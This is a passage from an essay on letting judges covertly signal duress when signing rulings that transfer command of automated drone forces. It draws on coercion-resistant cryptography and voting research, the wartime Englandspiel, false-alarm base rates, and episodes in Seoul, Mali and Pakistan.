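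### How much the coercer can control

Fraser and colleagues define three levels of protection, with names borrowed from research on electronic voting. "Receipt-free" originally meant that voters could not prove how they had voted, even if they wanted to sell their votes.

| Level | When the coercer can demand the signer's records | Whether he can also choose the random numbers and try to sign by himself |
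|---|---|---|
| Weak receipt-freeness | After all the signing | No |
| Strong receipt-freeness | At any time | No |
| Coercion-resistance | At any time | Yes |

A simpler design by the same researchers shows why the last column matters. The judge encrypts a 1 when signing freely and a 0 under duress, and uses deniable encryption to pass off the 0 as a 1. This is strongly receipt-free and more efficient. But if Baker takes the judge's signing key, he can encrypt a 1 himself, and the authenticator will accept his forgery. He could also dictate the random number in advance, work out what the encrypted 1 should look like, and see that the judge's version is different.

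The secret-number design withstands both attacks. If Baker signs by himself, he uses 81, the number the judge gave him. If he dictates the random number, the judge can obey exactly, because the only lie is about the secret number, which the judge chose before Baker arrived.

If Baker was present when the judge chose it, the protection disappears. Fraser and colleagues prove that no scheme of their kind can work if the coercer controls the random choices made during key generation. He can run the same calculation himself and get the judge's true secrets. If the judge publishes a different public key to avoid this, he will see that it doesn't match. The only way around this that the proof leaves is for the authenticator to give the signer a secret privately during key generation, as some earlier schemes did.

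The judges' key ceremony would therefore need a private part for each judge to choose the secret number and the panic rule off camera. The court should also make sure that nobody is threatening the judges that day.

Coladangelo and colleagues found that quantum computers could offer protection that ordinary ones can't. A judge would need a quantum computer to encrypt a message using their design, but the encrypted text is ordinary data. The randomness in the encryption comes from a quantum measurement, so a coercer can't dictate it in advance, and even a willing sender can't prove what the encrypted text contains.

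### The last-minute problem in elections

Researchers on internet voting have studied coercion for longer than researchers on signatures have. One common defence lets people vote more than once and counts only the last ballot, so a voter can obey a coercer and later replace the ballot in private. A coercer can counter this by coming back just before voting closes.

Loki, a voting system proposed in 2024, was meant to solve this without giving voters a secret to store. Each ballot had to list the earlier ballots the voter had cast freely. A voter under pressure would give the coercer a false list, and a trusted server would disregard the coerced ballot. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that a coercer could often guess the true list, because most people vote only once. Using figures from Estonia's 2021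 local elections, where about 95 percent of online voters cast a single ballot, they calculated that a coercer with time to submit three ballots would succeed at least 80 percent of the time.

They then proved that the problem goes well beyond Loki. A large class of voting systems can't resist last-minute coercion unless the voters and the authorities have agreed on secrets in advance. The only alternative is to guarantee voters a period free of coercion at the end. The theorem applies to systems that meet these conditions:

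- Each ballot carries a signal, possibly an empty one, that the server uses to decide whether the voter cast it freely.
- The last valid ballot counts.
- The server always accepts a signal that a voter has produced honestly.
- The public check of the result succeeds if all the recorded ballots are properly formed.
- The server can judge each voter's signals from that voter's records alone.

The theorem also assumes a real chance that people vote in each of the first two time slots. Qiao and colleagues believe all known systems designed to resist coercion meet the five conditions.

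The proof relies on the fact that, without an agreed secret, the coercer can do anything the voter can. If a later ballot easily overrides an earlier one, the coercer votes after the voter. If the system makes overriding difficult, the coercer votes first, and the voter has to overcome that difficulty.

The repaired scheme gives each voter a long random credential at registration. Under pressure, the voter hands over a different random string, and the server ignores ballots that contain it. This works only if nobody can eavesdrop on registration and the server is honest when it issues the credentials. The server also sees the credentials when it checks the ballots, so voters have to trust it more than in some slower systems.

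The theorem concerns ballots and a published count, so it doesn't apply directly to signed rulings, but its reasoning seems to carry over. A higher-numbered ruling replaces a lower one, much as a later ballot replaces an earlier one, so Baker can wait for ruling 42 and then force the judges to sign ruling 43. If the designers made rulings hard to replace, he could seize the judges first and force them to sign ruling 42 in his favour. Either way, a judge needs to know something that Baker can't get from the device or the public record. Fraser and colleagues' proof about key generation supports the same conclusion for signatures.

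A coercion-free period is less promising for a court than for an election. Election officials can at least try to give voters some privacy just before voting closes, but a dispute over command has no closing time. If rulings took effect an hour after publication, Baker could hold the judges for that hour. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), a proposal for voting through delegates, lists a similar attack among those it doesn't prevent, in which a coercer has the ballot posted just before the deadline and checks that nothing follows it.

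On the other hand, nine judges can agree on secrets in advance much more easily than a million voters can. The judges have to attend a key ceremony anyway, and they can practise using a panic password there.

No duress signal helps if Baker demands that the judges sign nothing. Loki had a related weakness, because a coercer who ordered a voter to abstain could sometimes tell from the public record whether the voter had obeyed. Fraser and colleagues point out that a signer can hardly deny making a public signature. A judge who secretly signed for Adams after promising Baker not to would be exposed as soon as the ruling appeared with that judge's signature. A combined signature, which doesn't reveal who signed, would give the judge some cover.

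### Who should be able to read the mark?

None of these researchers discusses weapons, so the consequences for automated forces are inferences from work on smartcards, signatures and votes.

The most convenient design would let every drone read the mark and reject a coerced ruling by itself, even when out of contact. But Baker could then use any drone he had to check the judges' signatures for the mark. Håstad and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in one of their schemes, where an attacker who obtains the receiver's private information can detect that the device has changed its secret. In a force of 20,000 drones, every drone would hold that private information, and Baker would probably control some of them from the start.

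Someone coercing the judges might be able to detect a duress mark without opening a drone. He could show a drone the new ruling while the judges were still in the room and see whether it obeyed. Tamper-resistant hardware wouldn't prevent this, because he would only need to watch what the drone did. If it didn't obey, he could threaten the judges and make them sign again.

A single authenticator in a safe place avoids that test, but the forces must then get its response before acting on a ruling. This has the same problem as online certificate checks, because Baker can jam the link and exploit whichever rule the drones follow when they get no response.

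It might be better for the authenticator to countersign each ruling that carries no duress mark. Drones would require the countersignature as well as the judges' five signatures. They wouldn't need live contact with the authenticator, because units could pass the countersigned ruling to each other like any other message. Baker could still delay the ruling by cutting off the authenticator, so the authenticator would need several independent ways to receive rulings and send its answers.

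| Who can read the mark | How Baker could test for it | What he gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone | Try the ruling on one drone | Little, once the ruling has arrived |
| A central authenticator, and drones act if it doesn't answer | Watch whether the drones obey | The coerced ruling takes effect |
| A central authenticator, and drones wait for its countersignature | Watch whether a countersignature appears | The genuine ruling is delayed |

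All three arrangements are flawed because the coercer can see when a marked ruling fails. Fraser and colleagues give two examples. In one, a member of an organisation is forced to endorse a colleague for a post. The authenticator can turn the colleague down and invent another reason. In the other, a victim is forced to sign a transfer of money. The bank can refuse to pay, but the coercer will notice that no money has arrived, and it is hard to think of a convincing excuse. The researchers conclude that their signatures are unsuitable for such a transfer.

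A ruling on command is much more like the transfer. Baker will know within minutes whether the drones are following his orders, and he will still be holding the judges. Blaming a radio fault or an expired certificate might work once, but only if such faults were common enough to be believable.

The court could gain some time by delaying every ruling, marked or not, by the same fixed period. This follows Clark and Hengartner's principle that a visible lock must not depend on which password the victim used. If all countersignatures came 24 hours after signing, Baker would learn nothing from their absence on the first day. But the genuine ruling for Adams would also take a day longer, and Baker would remain in command until then.

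The mark could instead be used only to call for help while the visible process continues, as in Imanda and Rasmussen's scheme, where the website loads normally. Clark and Hengartner similarly distinguish reactions the attacker can't see, such as a silent alarm, from those he can. A hidden reaction is safer for the judges, but it would leave the drones obeying Baker in the meantime. Deciding how to send an alarm therefore doesn't settle what the forces should do when they receive one.

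### An authenticator nobody can check

The authenticator couldn't forge a ruling, but it could withhold its countersignature from a genuine one and claim that the judges had acted under duress. The public couldn't easily check the claim. Clark and Hengartner describe the same difficulty in internet voting, where voters want proof that the server counted their real ballots and discarded the coerced ones, but a coercer could use that proof too. If the authenticator published evidence of which signatures were marked, Baker would know which judges had defied him.

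Putting the authenticator in the defence ministry would give Baker the veto and let him read the marks. A clerk at the court would be easy to capture along with the judges. The foreign judges who watch the emergency signing would be better because they are out of his reach and might already have seen signs of coercion. The authenticator's private key could be split among, say, five of them, with three needed to read a mark or countersign a ruling. A country might not want foreigners to have a veto over its commander-in-chief, though. It could instead use retired judges living in different places within the country, but Baker could find them more easily.

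If the court suspected the authenticator of lying, the judges could appear together in public, in a place that Baker didn't control, and confirm that they had signed freely. That would help persuade people, but the drones would still lack the countersignature. So the law would have to provide a way to replace the authenticator, and replacing the authenticator's key would carry all the risks of replacing any other key.

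A system can also make coercion visible to everyone instead of relying on a secret authenticator. *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* (2017) describes a system called Caveat Coercitor, which uses an election's public record to calculate an upper limit on the share of coerced votes. It can detect the use of stolen credentials even if the voter doesn't know they were stolen. A court's equivalent might be a public alarm whenever the same judge's key has signed two contradictory rulings. The alarm would need no hidden marks or trusted reader, but it wouldn't protect a judge in Baker's hands, and it would miss a coerced ruling if the judge had no chance to sign a contrary one. Dishonest voters can also fake evidence of coercion, which the system's designers suggested making an offence. A judge who wanted to obstruct a lawful ruling could likewise set off the alarm by signing a contradictory one.

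## Would a duress signal be heeded, and what should the forces then do?

In March 1942 Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for the British, sent a duress signal from German captivity. His superiors in London noticed it but kept sending agents, who were captured when they parachuted in. A coerced judge's signal could also be ignored. Even if the authenticator accepted the signal, the designers of the automated forces would need to have decided in advance what the machines should do next.

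### Lauwers and the missing mistakes

Lauwers belonged to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had created to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. SOE had taught him to show that he was free by getting the sixteenth letter of each message wrong, or a later multiple of sixteen, such as the 32nd. If the Germans caught him, he could transmit for them as long as he left the mistake out.

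They arrested him in The Hague on 6 March with three coded messages in his possession, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. They knew that agents used such checks and demanded his. Håstad and colleagues recount that in two of the three messages the sixteenth letter happened to be the "o" in "stop", so he told them that his check was to misspell that word. They believed the lie because it fitted the messages.

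On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction, without the real check that he had included correctly in all 17 messages he sent as a free man. MI6, the intelligence service that then received SOE's radio traffic, spotted the omission and told SOE. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed one agent's arrival, but before the end of the month another, Nol Baatsen, landed among people working for the Germans.

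Lauwers then refused to continue. He resumed after Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge of the deception, promised him that nobody would execute the captured agents. Lauwers also suspected that London had understood his signal and was deceiving the Germans, partly because it dropped so few supplies at first. From his cell he couldn't tell whether London was pretending to be fooled or had missed the signal. A coerced judge would have the same difficulty, because forces that hid their response well would appear not to have responded.

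He later said he had also worked the word "caught" into his transmissions in pieces. The British burned SOE's telegrams after the war, so nobody can check this.

London handled Han Jordaan, another captured operator, even worse. When a German transmitted in his name without his check, London replied with a reminder to include it. His captors learned from the reply that he had held something back, and under pressure he gave them the real check.

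SOE announced new arrivals over the captured radios, so the Germans knew where to wait. Becker and Becker (2024), in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*, count 51 Dutch SOE agents whom the Germans captured. According to Hansard's *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, accepted in 1953 as "substantially correct" that the Germans had captured 54 agents and executed 47 of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp. The 47 apparently include seven Britons. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on the supply flights.

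The same kind of warning worked with MI6, which was willing to lose a radio link over it. MI6 broke off contact when its captured operator Willem van der Reyden left out his check, and again when the Germans tried to use the radio of another agent, Peter Niermeyer.

Two SOE agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and reported from Switzerland that the Germans controlled the whole network. Giskes had already used a captured radio to tell London that both men had changed sides. The British arrested them when they arrived in February 1944 and released them only in June. Baker could use the same trick by announcing that Adams had bribed the authenticator.

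### Why London carried on

Becker and Becker quote the British Foreign Office's 1949 findings on why SOE had not acted on the missing checks. Many messages arrived too garbled to show whether the check was there, many agents forgot it, and SOE had learned from experience in other countries not to treat an omission as decisive. The Foreign Office added that people who run secret operations resist the idea that their own agent is in enemy hands.

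Apart from that resistance, these are reasons to think most alarms were false. But TracesOfWar points out that SOE investigated each omission separately and never looked at the pattern over time. If a free operator forgot the check one time in ten, and each lapse was independent, a single omission would mean little, but five in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 times.

Ivo Mallet, a Foreign Office official, considered four explanations for why SOE's Dutch section missed signs of captured radios: treason, a deliberate plan to wipe out the agents, a plan to sacrifice them to build up a German double agent, and plain stupidity, laziness or carelessness. He found the last the least unlikely. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in 1950 that there had been no treason but that the British had made serious mistakes. Van der Mandele, a Dutch economist, suggests that psychologists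 would call it "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity, and notes that the Dutch section was not the only part of SOE to miss such signs.

Some writers deny that it was a mistake, and Lauwers himself always believed that the British had knowingly sacrificed the agents. Wolters (2003), in *Dossier Nordpol. Het Englandspiel onder de loep*, argued that MI6 and the committee running Britain's double agents knew of Lauwers's arrest and used the captured radios to mislead the Germans about Allied plans, without telling SOE's Dutch section. Becker and Becker reply that this theory rests on no established fact and ignores whatever contradicts it. It is also hard to see why Britain would keep losing aircraft and crews to maintain the pretence. The burned telegrams leave some room for doubt, but error seems much the better explanation.

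His belief points to a danger that better training wouldn't remove. An authenticator might read the mark correctly and still let the coerced ruling stand, because it preferred Baker or thought resistance would kill too many people.

### When most alarms are false

Blizard's doubts were not foolish in themselves. An alarm's value depends on how often the thing it warns of really happens. In this illustration, a duress signal catches 90 percent of coerced rulings and goes off by mistake in one free ruling in 1,000:

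| | One ruling in 10,000 is coerced | One ruling in ten is coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings considered | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Coerced rulings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 8% | 99% |

A duress signal is almost conclusive during a coup but almost worthless in a quiet country. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 11,000, only about half the alarms in a quiet country would be real.

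A court that rehearses every three months would produce nearly all its signatures in quiet times, so its authenticator might see several false alarms and no real one in 20 years, and would learn to ignore them before a real one came. The authenticator should therefore consider the circumstances as well as the duress mark. Soldiers around the courthouse, a judge who has stopped answering the telephone and a ruling that reverses last week's all make coercion more likely. The authenticator should write down beforehand how much weight each of these carries, because when a real alarm comes, Baker's friends will argue that everything is normal.

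### What panic buttons show

Nobody knows how often judges would send a duress signal by mistake. The nearest evidence comes from alarms for shops, homes and banks, and less of it covers duress codes than their fame suggests. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), which Congress had ordered, found that no bank had ever installed an emergency PIN at a cash machine. The agency thought that emergency PINs and alarm buttons might cause some false alarms and put some customers in more danger, but it had too little data to say how much. The simplest scheme, typing the PIN backwards, fails for PINs such as 2222 or 4334, which are the same in both directions.

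A few cash machines did have alarm buttons. Consumerist's *Mugging Alarms On ATMs Are Expensive And Useless* (2010) reports that one such machine in a pilot produced 500 false calls to the police and no report of a real robbery. For alarms in general, the Atherton Police Department in California cites a US Justice Department study in which 94 to 98 percent of calls to the police were false. Most of these probably came from burglar alarms, which a cat or a draught can set off, so the figure is weak evidence about a code that a person has to enter on purpose.

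Police try to limit false alarms in ways that could endanger a coerced judge. In Britain, they could withdraw their response to a shop's personal alarms for up to three months after two false activations in a year, according to the trade publication IFSEC Global. If an authenticator followed a similar rule, Baker could get the response withdrawn by having a friend on the court set off two false alarms in the spring. Hamilton Police's *Alarm Tip Sheet*, from Canada, recommends panic buttons that sound a siren, and a call to the premises before anyone sends officers. Both steps reduce false alarms, but they would also tell a coercer that his victim had called for help, as London's reminder told Jordaan's captors. An authenticator should check an alarm by watching the courthouse or asking people outside it, and never by asking the judge.

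Training may help. *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms*, from the police in Louisville, Kentucky, recommends reserving duress alarms for people at special risk and having them drill frequently. Nine judges who attend key ceremonies could hold such drills more easily than thousands of bank customers.

*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people and found that they considered critical systems and institutions a suitable use for duress passwords, because a successful attack on one could do so much harm. They also saw a use for them in personal accounts such as banking. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether people would remember such a password at gunpoint, or whether anyone would act on the signal.

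### One judge's alarm

If a single duress mark could void a ruling, a judge who had lost the argument could secretly cancel the result. Honest mistakes would also produce false marks. If five signers each erred once in 1,000 times, about one in 200 uncoerced rulings would carry a false mark. In the quiet country, only 2 percent of alarms would then be genuine.

If the alarm required marks from two of the five judges, errors would set it off only about once in 100,000 rulings, so even in the quiet country it would be right about 91 percent of the time. If Baker held all five judges and each had a 90 percent chance of sending the signal, the alarm would miss only about one coerced ruling in 2,000. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if a confusing rehearsal had taught everybody the wrong code.

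Two dissenters could still conspire. A better rule would let each mark cancel only the signature that carries it, and would require five unmarked signatures. If all nine judges sign to certify the result, four of them could falsely mark a free ruling and it would still stand. If Baker held five judges and forced them to sign, a single mark would leave him one signature short. If he held all nine, he would succeed only if at least five of them sent no signal. If each judge again had a 90 percent chance of signalling, that would happen about once in 1,100 attempts, though forcing the judges to choose between their PINs by coin toss would still give him even odds.

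When only the majority signs, this rule lets one judge secretly block a ruling. After a five-to-four vote, a judge in the majority could announce support for Adams, then sign with the duress mark. Any of the five could also block the ruling by openly refusing to sign, but that would damage that judge's reputation. The authenticator should therefore tell the judges privately, once they are safe, whose marks it found.

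Judges might also claim duress afterwards. A judge who signed freely for Adams could say a week later, when Baker seemed likely to win, that Adams's people had made threats. The lack of a duress mark would be evidence against the claim, but not proof, since a terrified judge may forget the code. A late claim should go to a hearing, and the ruling should stay in force until then, because otherwise Baker could undo any ruling by frightening one judge after it was signed.

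### What should the drones do?

Ruling 42 has put Adams in command, and ruling 43, in favor of Baker, arrives with too many marks. The drones could ignore ruling 43 and go on obeying Adams. They could refuse new orders and carry on with the last ones that nobody disputed, such as patrolling the border. They could stand down and return to base, as they would if two valid rulings conflicted. Or they could wait for a second institution, such as the legislature, to confirm or reject the ruling.

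Which of these helps the coercer depends on what he needs from the drones. He may want them to fight for him, or he may only need them to do nothing because he has loyal human soldiers or a foreign ally.

| Response to the alarm | If the coercer wants action | If the coercer wants paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ruling | He fails, unless he is already the commander | He fails, because the drones still have a commander |
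| Hold the last undisputed orders | He gets no new attacks, but any old orders that suit him continue | He largely succeeds, because the drones can't react to anything new |
| Stand down | He fails | He succeeds completely |
| Ask a second institution | He has to capture that one too | He succeeds if the drones wait idle and he can keep it from meeting |

Ignoring the ruling looks best in the table, but it always favours whoever is already in command. If Baker were the commander and the court had just ruled freely for Adams, enough false duress marks would keep Baker in office.

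As a reasonable compromise, the forces could ask the legislature and, until it answers, ignore the marked ruling and restrict the existing commander. He could use the drones against an attack from abroad but not in the capital or against either institution. A machine can apply limits based on place more easily than limits based on purpose, since Baker would describe any crowd of protesters as foreign agents.

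The designers also have to decide what happens if the legislature never answers. If the marked ruling took effect after 48 hours of silence, Baker would surround the parliament until the time ran out. If the ruling lapsed and the restrictions ended, an existing commander could do the same. If the ruling lapsed but the restrictions stayed in force, neither side would gain from delay, though the army would be weaker until the dispute ended.

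### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Sometimes the whole country can see the coercion, and no hidden mark is necessary. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members, 151 of 300, demand it.

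Police blocked the gates, so the speaker, Woo Won-shik, and many members climbed over the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building, where staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. Members urged Woo to hold the vote at once, but he waited until the motion was formally before the chamber so that nobody could challenge the procedure later. At about 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party in favour. The Assembly's television channel broadcast the session live, and members streamed it from their phones.

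The soldiers began to leave soon after, and Yoon gave way at about 4:30 a.m. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to drag the members out. Yoon denied this. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements to stop before crossing a bridge on the way to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

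A signed vote might have saved three and a half hours, because automated forces could have obeyed the Assembly at 1 a.m. without waiting for Yoon. But drones with orders to clear the chamber at midnight might have done so before the Assembly could vote. The colonel stopped his reinforcements on his own judgement. Automated forces would instead need a rule, set in advance, that no commander may send them into the building where the court or the legislature meets.

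It would be a mistake to void every decision made near armed men, since anyone could then cancel a vote by sending a platoon. The test should be whom the decision helps. Yoon's supporters could have argued that a vote with soldiers in the building was made under duress, but Yoon had sent the soldiers, and his threats are very unlikely to have produced a unanimous vote against him.

### A resignation in Mali

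Openness protected the Assembly because its members could still act. President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta of Mali lost that ability on 18 August 2020, when mutinous soldiers arrested him and took him to an army camp. Around midnight he appeared on state television in a face mask, dissolved the parliament and resigned, asking whether he really had a choice.

The duress was hard to miss, but the resignation still worked. Other West African governments first demanded Keïta's return to office. Within days their mediators reported that he had told them, while still in the soldiers' custody, that nobody had forced him to resign and that he didn't want his office back. The governments soon dropped their demand and asked only that the soldiers hand power to a civilian.

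Drones could ignore a commander's resignation made in custody until he repeats it in a safe place. But he would then still be in command, and his captors could force him to give orders. The law should therefore treat detention as temporary incapacity and pass command to a deputy. Because this gives the deputy a reason to want the commander detained, the court or the legislature should have to confirm the change within a few days.

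### Void, voidable and too late

Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening or harming the state's representative. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force against another in breach of the United Nations Charter. The drafters had in mind Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, who signed away his country's independence in Berlin in March 1939 after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

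Baker could use either kind of threat. He might hold a judge's daughter hostage, or threaten to shell the capital unless the court ruled for him. In the second case, the judges might sincerely conclude that ruling for Baker would save the most lives. By analogy with Article 52, the ruling should still be void, and the judges should use their duress signal even though nobody has threatened them personally.

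Under the convention, a state that behaves as though a treaty were valid can lose the right to challenge it for some defects, but not for coercion. This is a good rule for courts too. A forced ruling shouldn't become lawful just because the judges kept quiet for months under Baker's guard.

The convention is much weaker on who decides whether coercion occurred. A state that alleges coercion must notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object. If they object and no settlement is reached within 12 months, either side can start a conciliation process, but the result isn't binding. The International Court of Justice also requires proof. In 1973, when Iceland hinted that British naval pressure had forced it into a fishing agreement, the court refused to consider "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence".

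In much of the English-speaking world, a contract signed under threat is usually voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. Machines shouldn't treat coerced rulings this way, because Baker would command the drones until the judges were free to object. Contract law also addresses the burden of proof. In *Barton v Armstrong*, decided in 1973, an Australian businessman had signed a deal after death threats, though he also had commercial reasons to sign. The Privy Council held that the threats needed to be only one of his reasons, and that the man who made them had to prove they had contributed nothing to the decision. If enough signatures carry marks, the claimant who gains from the ruling should likewise have to prove that the judges were free.

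Captive judges can't hear that proof, so someone else has to. The authenticator could make a provisional decision within hours by withholding its countersignature, and the legislature could confirm or overrule that decision within days. The judges should make the final decision by repeating or withdrawing the ruling once they are out of Baker's reach.

### Judges who sign willingly

A duress signal works only if the judges want to send it. If Baker has filled the court with people who agree with him, they will sign for him with their real PINs, and the authenticator will detect nothing wrong.

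Pakistan's Supreme Court went from coercion to capture in a few days. On 3 November 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, who was both president and army chief, suspended the constitution. That evening seven judges under Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry issued an order forbidding the move and told military commanders not to act on it. The army obeyed Musharraf, and the authorities confined the judges to their homes. Musharraf required judges to swear a new oath to stay in office, and most of the Supreme Court refused. He appointed new judges to join the few who took it, and on 6 November the new bench set aside the seven judges' order.

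Musharraf didn't need to force Chaudhry to sign anything, because the oath let him keep only the judges who wouldn't resist. Some of those judges may have been afraid, and others may have agreed with him. The Supreme Court declared the emergency unconstitutional in July 2009, nearly two years after it began. By then the government had changed, Musharraf had left office and Chaudhry had been reinstated.

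Signed rulings could have made this harder if drones accepted signatures only from judges whose certificates were at least 90 days old. The new appointees' signatures would not have counted, and the few sitting judges who took the oath would have fallen short of the threshold. The duress signal would help if only part of the court had been captured. If Baker had three willing judges on a court of nine and forced two others to sign, their duress marks would leave him with only three of the five valid signatures he needed.

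Neither measure stops a claimant who lawfully fills each vacancy over ten years. He ends up with nine valid certificates and no duress marks, and the drones will obey the court he appointed.
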